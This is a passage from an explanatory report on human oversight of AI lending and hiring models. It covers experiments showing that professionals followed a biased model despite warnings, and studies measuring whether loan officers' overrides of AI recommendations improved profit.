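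The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth EUR 4.30, which grew to 300. They could return any amount to the lender, and returned 108 on average. The researchers used the results to train two AI models for lending. Both used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" model also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out. A second pair of models predicted how many sums a job applicant would complete in five minutes.

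Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group had no AI, one had the fair model and one had the generic model, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
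|---|---|---|
| None | choices favoured women | choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | bias disappeared | bias remained |
| Generic AI | choices favoured men | choices favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women, whereas professionals without AI had favoured them. The fair model removed the gender bias, but German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, and Ital professionals tended to prefer Italian ones. Human oversight therefore failed to prevent both the software's discrimination and the professionals' own. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

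Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This probably reduced the effect of the generic model's discrimination, since software deciding alone would have chosen the higher-graded applicant every time, but it also reduced the benefit of the model's accuracy. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI throughout, and those who had AI earned no more than those without it.

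Gaudeul and colleagues had also worried that biased staff might use a fair AI as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, because personal preferences influenced choices equally with and without AI.

The lending task differed greatly from real lending. Applicants who returned little money were being selfish, whereas most borrowers who default have run out of money. The professionals had no documents to check and could not speak to anyone, so they could not use the knowledge that might justify an override. The fair model was fair only in the sense that it ignored two facts, and characteristics such as income can still be related to gender. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and a list of grades do not make people correct a biased system, but weaker evidence about how a trained reviewer with the applicant's file would act.

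In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The bank's management is in a position to provide both, because it sets the override rules and has the repayment data.

Paying people for loan performance can also discourage them from looking for discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders with an AI that predicted default. They were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic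 details or presented the explanations as purely financial. A bank that pays officers for loan performance may therefore have to show the explanations automatically, because officers may avoid them if given the choice.

Evidence from actual lenders shows that the direction of human bias varies. In *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026), Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega studied a bank in Peru that tested a credit score based on a psychological questionnaire. Small-business applicants above a threshold automatically received an offer, and loan officers assessed those below it. Among applicants close to the threshold, women assessed by officers were less likely to take out loans. Officers' bias is one explanation, but women may also have turned down offers, perhaps because the terms were poor.

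*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that Hu, Huang and colleagues found evaluators at a microlender favoured women. The bias came partly from a preference for lending to women and partly from evaluators' beliefs about them. In simulations, removing either part made lending fairer and increased the lender's profit. Algorithms trained on the evaluators' past decisions were less biased than the evaluators, even when they were not designed to be fair, and removing the bias from the training data improved them further.

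Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment gives the most encouraging result for human review. When evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, they reduced defaults and gender gaps shrank. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had explanations but only six facts about each applicant. That may be why they did not correct the generic model, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

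### The trial with commercial-bank loan officers

The registered trial by Su and colleagues, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, could show whether these results hold for bank staff deciding on real applications. The plan covers 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. It assigns 100 officers to work without the AI assistant and 50 to each of two versions of it. The trial is registered to end on 30 September 2027, a year after officers were due to stop using the assistant, which gives the approved loans more time to succeed or fail.

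Su and colleagues also plan to compare assisted officers with the AI alone. They can use the AI's recorded assessments to work out which loans it would have approved. But the comparison will be incomplete, because applicants the officers refused will have no repayment record.

The trial may also be too small to detect a modest effect on defaults. Suppose officers approve 60% of the applications, or 1,500 loans with the assistant and 1,500 without, and 4% of the loans made without it, or 60, default. An assistant that prevented a quarter of these defaults would reduce the number to 45, which would be valuable to the bank. Yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, and more often if some officers are consistently better than others. The trial is more likely to show how often officers change their minds, because every application provides evidence of that,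 including those that are rejected.

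## Loan records showing when overruling the AI pays

The trial with commercial-bank loan officers is still running, but a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province already has records of what its AI recommended, what the officer decided and what the borrower repaid. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, by Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao, analyses 18,490 of the lender's loans from 2024. The lender is a licensed lending company, not a bank, and its customers typically borrow a few hundred thousand yuan.

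### Why the lender brought officers back

Loan officers made every decision at this lender from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them all from 2021. In mid-2023 the lender hired new officers and gave them the final say. The AI had charged risky applicants higher interest rates, but after regulators capped rates, it refused so many applicants that the lender struggled to grow. The lender also wanted to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more, according to slides that Chen and colleagues presented in May 2026. It brought officers back to approve more loans, so their return is not evidence that the AI predicted repayment badly.

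An applicant first deals with a customer officer, who brings in business and helps with the form. The AI then analyses more than 20,000 variables, including records from the central bank's credit register, and recommends approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it would refuse. A loan officer receives this report, meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, and asks for more information if needed. The loan officer then decides and justifies the decision in written comments. Because officers see the recommendation before the meeting, the records do not show what they would have decided alone.

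The officers were more generous than the AI on every term. They approved an average of 161,846 yuan, compared with the AI's 126,947, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and for 25 months instead of 17. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved. The data cover only approved loans, so they don't show what share of the AI's refusals the officers overturned.

### The assumption that changed the average

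Chen and colleagues measure an officer's contribution by comparing two profits on the same borrower:

contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

If the officer's terms earn 6,000 yuan on a 200,000-yuan loan and the AI's terms would have earned 7,000, the officer's contribution is −1,000/200,000, or −0.5%.

The first profit comes from the borrower's actual payments, but the second has to be calculated because nobody borrowed on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues changed how they calculated it between the December 2025 and April 2026 versions of their study, and the average contribution went from negative to positive.

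| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit on officers' terms (yuan) | 13,153 | 13,153 |
| Average profit on the AI's terms (yuan) | 13,377 | 12,109 |
| Mean contribution | −0.50% | +0.21% |
| Median contribution | +0.02% | +0.18% |
| Loans with a positive contribution | 52% | 57% |

The officers' profits are the same in both versions, but Chen and colleagues changed the interest rate they assumed for loans that the AI wanted to refuse. In December, they used the rate the AI had suggested for the borrower, which was often so high that the borrower might not have accepted it. In April, they used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, because the lender could have lent the money to someone else. This reduced the average rate on the AI's side of the comparison from 18.2% to 16.4%.

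The newer assumption is more sensible but only partly fixes the problem, because it combines other borrowers' interest rate with this borrower's repayments. If an officer overrides the AI's refusal and the borrower defaults, the calculation records a loss for the AI as well, even though the lender would not have made the loan if it had followed the AI's advice.

The average therefore cannot show whether overruling the AI is profitable. Comparing officers' contributions under different conditions is more informative, as long as errors in the calculated profit do not vary with those conditions.

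### Family support, home provinces and a screen on the wall

The table gives the difference in contribution between loans that met a condition and loans that did not, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Condition | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.86 | +0.46 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.22 |
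| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind the usual number of approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere | −1.39 | −1.47 |
| Officer approved the loan in a peak hour | −0.24 | −0.23 |

Officers contributed more when they recorded soft information. One noted that a food processor's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another explained that a borrower involved in a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Anyone could check the lawsuit detail in the court papers, so it is actually hard information, like the German couple's severance letter.

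Personal ties had the opposite effect. A shared home province was associated with a contribution about 2,000 yuan lower on a loan of 200,000 yuan. The December version also reports lower contributions when the officer set an interest rate no higher than the customer officer had suggested, a choice that may reflect a friendship between the two.

Targets also mattered. The lender showed officers' approvals on a large screen in their meeting room, and officers who approved more loans were likely to get a larger bonus. Chen and colleagues count officers as under pressure if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than the average officer had by the same time in the previous week. This measure is rough because the median officer approved 720 loans in the year, about three per working day, so a single loan could put an officer ahead or behind. An officer might also fall behind because the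 day's applications were weak.

Contributions were lower during the peak hours, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. This fits the idea that tired or hurried officers decide less well, but the effect is small.

The largest difference is for borrowers with loans elsewhere, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The December version treats these applications as complex cases, in which people struggle to weigh many facts. The 2026 slides use the same measure as a sign of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the AI has an advantage in such cases. The measure does not show whether an officer is confused by a borrower's debts or distrusts the AI's assessment of them. A more direct sign of aversion is an officer's request for hard information that the AI had already processed. Contributions were 0.5 points lower after such requests, but this effect was no longer statistically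 significant when Chen and colleagues considered all the conditions together.

The December version also separates overrides of a refusal from loans that the AI had recommended approving. When officers overrode a refusal, an explanation of a lawsuit was associated with a contribution 1.1 points higher. When they agreed with the AI, the difference was 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A shared home province was associated with a contribution 1.6 points lower for overrides and 0.5 points lower for the other loans. Good evidence and favouritism both seem to matter most when officers approve a loan against the AI's advice.

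These findings are little help in predicting what an officer will contribute on a single loan. The standard deviation of officers' contributions was more than six percentage points, and all the conditions in the December version, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explained only about 3% of the variation.

### When defaults began to count

Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on those loans over the previous 12 months. The 2026 slides compare conditions before and after the change.

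| Difference in contribution (percentage points) | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Same home province | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Peak hour | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The results for family support and home province are what an economist would expect. Once defaults affect the evaluation, the officer has more reason to avoid favours to people from the same province and to use knowledge about the borrower. The December version shows the same pattern, with a larger increase for family support, from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

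But pressure and fatigue did more harm after the change. Officers still had to approve many loans but now also had to choose them more carefully, which Chen and colleagues suggest made the work more mentally demanding. A bank that adds loan quality to its bonus scheme may therefore also need to lower the target for the number of loans.

The comparison has no control group because the policy applied to all officers from the same day. By the second half of the year, officers had six more months of experience with the AI, and the mix of applicants may have changed. Chen and colleagues also left out loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more of the later ones. Their sample contains 11,374 loans from the first half of the year and 7,113 from the second. The lender could have learned more by introducing the policy for half the officers first.

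### Credit for a larger limit

A worked example in Chen and colleagues' appendix shows how sensitive their measure is. The AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the calculation assumes the borrower would have drawn only half as much under the AI's terms. The lender would then have earned 3,491, so the officer's contribution is +2.4%.

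Yet the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000. If the borrower had drawn all of it on the AI's terms, the profit would have been 2 × 3,491 = 6,982, and the officer's contribution would have been −1.0%.

An officer who raises the limit is therefore almost automatically judged right if the borrower repays, even if the borrower never needed the higher limit. In the December version, officers could depart from the AI on the amount, the rate, the term and the decision to lend. In the analysis that included all four, the amount accounted for 89% of the explanatory power.

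In one check, reported in the 2026 slides, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same sum under the AI's terms, up to its limit, and the results were weaker. A shared home province still reduced the contribution by 0.9 points, and pressure to approve loans still reduced it by 0.4, but long comments, family support and peak hours no longer had a statistically significant effect. Among the types of soft information, only explanations of lawsuits and unusual cash flows remained significant at the usual 5% level. So the evidence that ties and targets make officers' decisions worse is stronger than the evidence that soft information makes them better.

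The effect of having loans elsewhere fell from 1.4 to 0.6 points in this check. Perhaps officers lent less to borrowers with other debts. That may be prudent, but the main measure counts it as lost profit whenever the borrower repays.

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College objects most strongly to another assumption, that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000, but the officer lends 200,000. The borrower cannot manage the larger debt and repays only 120,000, so the lender loses 80,000. The calculation assumes that the AI's loan would have lost half as much, 40,000, and puts the officer's contribution at −20%. But if the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan and the lender would have earned 7,000 on it, the true contribution is −43.5%. The assumption therefore understates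 the damage when a borrower defaults because the officer lent too much.

Chen and colleagues tested this by leaving out loans in default. The effects of ties, targets and loans elsewhere hardly changed, which suggests that they came mainly from the terms officers set, such as a lower interest rate for a borrower from the same province as the officer, rather than from bad debts. But leaving out defaults also leaves out the overrides that had the worst outcomes, so this test cannot measure their cost.

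Liu's other main concern is that the data leave out refused loans. Suppose one officer approves a loan after learning in the meeting that the borrower's son will help with the payments, and another refuses a loan after learning that the borrower has just lost their main customer. Only the first loan appears in the data, so the recorded soft information is mostly favourable, and Liu expects the study to overstate the benefit of soft information. For ties and targets, the study may instead understate the harm.

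The lender could narrow this gap by counting the applications that officers refused despite the AI's recommendation to approve them. Liu would worry little if these were under 5%, but much more if they were 20–30%. Liu also suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the AI's approval threshold, whose risks should be nearly the same.

### A credit union with busy officers

*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) supports some of these findings without relying on a calculated AI profit. It examined the quality of loans at a large American credit union, a lender owned by its members. Loans based on soft information turned out worse when officers were busy. According to MIT Sloan, soft information generally improved credit decisions, but limited attention and characteristics the officer shared with the borrower could counteract the benefit.

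The agreement matters because the two lenders differ in country, customers and measure of success. A bank that sends more cases to the same number of officers may therefore lose the benefit it hoped to get from their calls and meetings.

### What officers overlook in the file

Liu had earlier studied a Chinese lender whose officers had no AI. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) compared the officers' use of hard information with that of a machine-learning model. The 2020 version (Liu, 2020) describes more than 30,000 small-business loans made between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned applications to officers at random and charged every borrower much the same interest rate, so the officers' main decisions were whether to lend and how much. They worked from a file of 70 facts and some photographs, and could phone the borrower or the borrower's relatives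 or colleagues.

Liu trained the model on part of the data and used it to redistribute the loans in the rest. Each month, the largest loans went to the borrowers with the highest predicted chance of repaying, and the smallest to those with the lowest. The total amount lent stayed almost the same, but the lender's estimated profit rose by at least 38%. These results come from a simulation that covers only borrowers whom officers had approved.

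The officers used too little of the file. After splitting categories such as industry into separate yes-or-no variables, Liu found 147 variables that strongly predicted the model's estimate of repayment, while individual officers relied on between 25 and 56. Officers also tended to add facts up one by one, missing combinations such as a level of education that matters in one industry but not in another.

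Officers also overreacted to strikingly bad figures, giving borrowers who had one smaller loans than the model's estimates justified. Liu counts a figure as striking if it is among the worst 5% of all borrowers' figures for that item. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. In the odds calculation used for the electrician, this gives an evidence ratio of 28.1/15.8, or about 1.8. That would raise a 15% risk of default to 24% if nothing else in the file reflected the problem. Such a figure is a real warning, but most borrowers who have one still repay.

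The same striking figures also prompted officers to gather more soft information about the borrower. To measure soft information, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer's use of the file, and treated the part of the loan size that the model could not explain as the effect of soft information. Some of that remainder must be mood or chance, but it predicted profit, so officers had learned something useful. An officer who sees the electrician's five-month fall in income may give it too much weight, but is also more likely to call her and hear about the broken wrist. A bank could let a model weigh the figures and use the striking ones to decide whom an officer should call.

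### Managers who raised the risk rating

When officers in Zhejiang overruled the AI, they were mostly more generous, but managers at the large American bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied were more often stricter. They changed about 45% of the scorecard's ratings of business borrowers, moving 28% towards higher risk and 17% towards lower risk. At that bank, loan officers looked for new business and were judged on the number of deals, while separate managers set the ratings and were judged on the risk the bank took. In Zhejiang, the people who approved loans also gained from approving more. This suggests that the direction of overrides depends partly on how a lender divides and rewards the work, although the two lenders also had very different customers.

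The managers' decisions became easier for software to imitate over time. Software trained separately on each year's data matched 91% of their final ratings in 2010 and 96% in 2018. Managers may have come to rely more on the scorecard, or the scorecard may have improved. The software's accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points without the managers' assessments of factors such as a firm's management and market outlook, and without categories such as industry. The financial figures may already have reflected much of the same information.

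The software may have done well by recognising customers rather than by learning how managers think. The data contain an average of more than eight ratings for each of the 4,414 customers, so this could happen if some of a customer's ratings were in the training data and others in the test data. A fairer test would use only customers who were not in the training data.

Checking whether the managers were right would be harder still. The data cover 328 managers and 359 defaults over nine years, or about one default per manager. A lender of small loans can judge an officer's overrides within a year or two, but a bank that lends to large, safe businesses may never see enough defaults to tell a perceptive manager from a lucky one.
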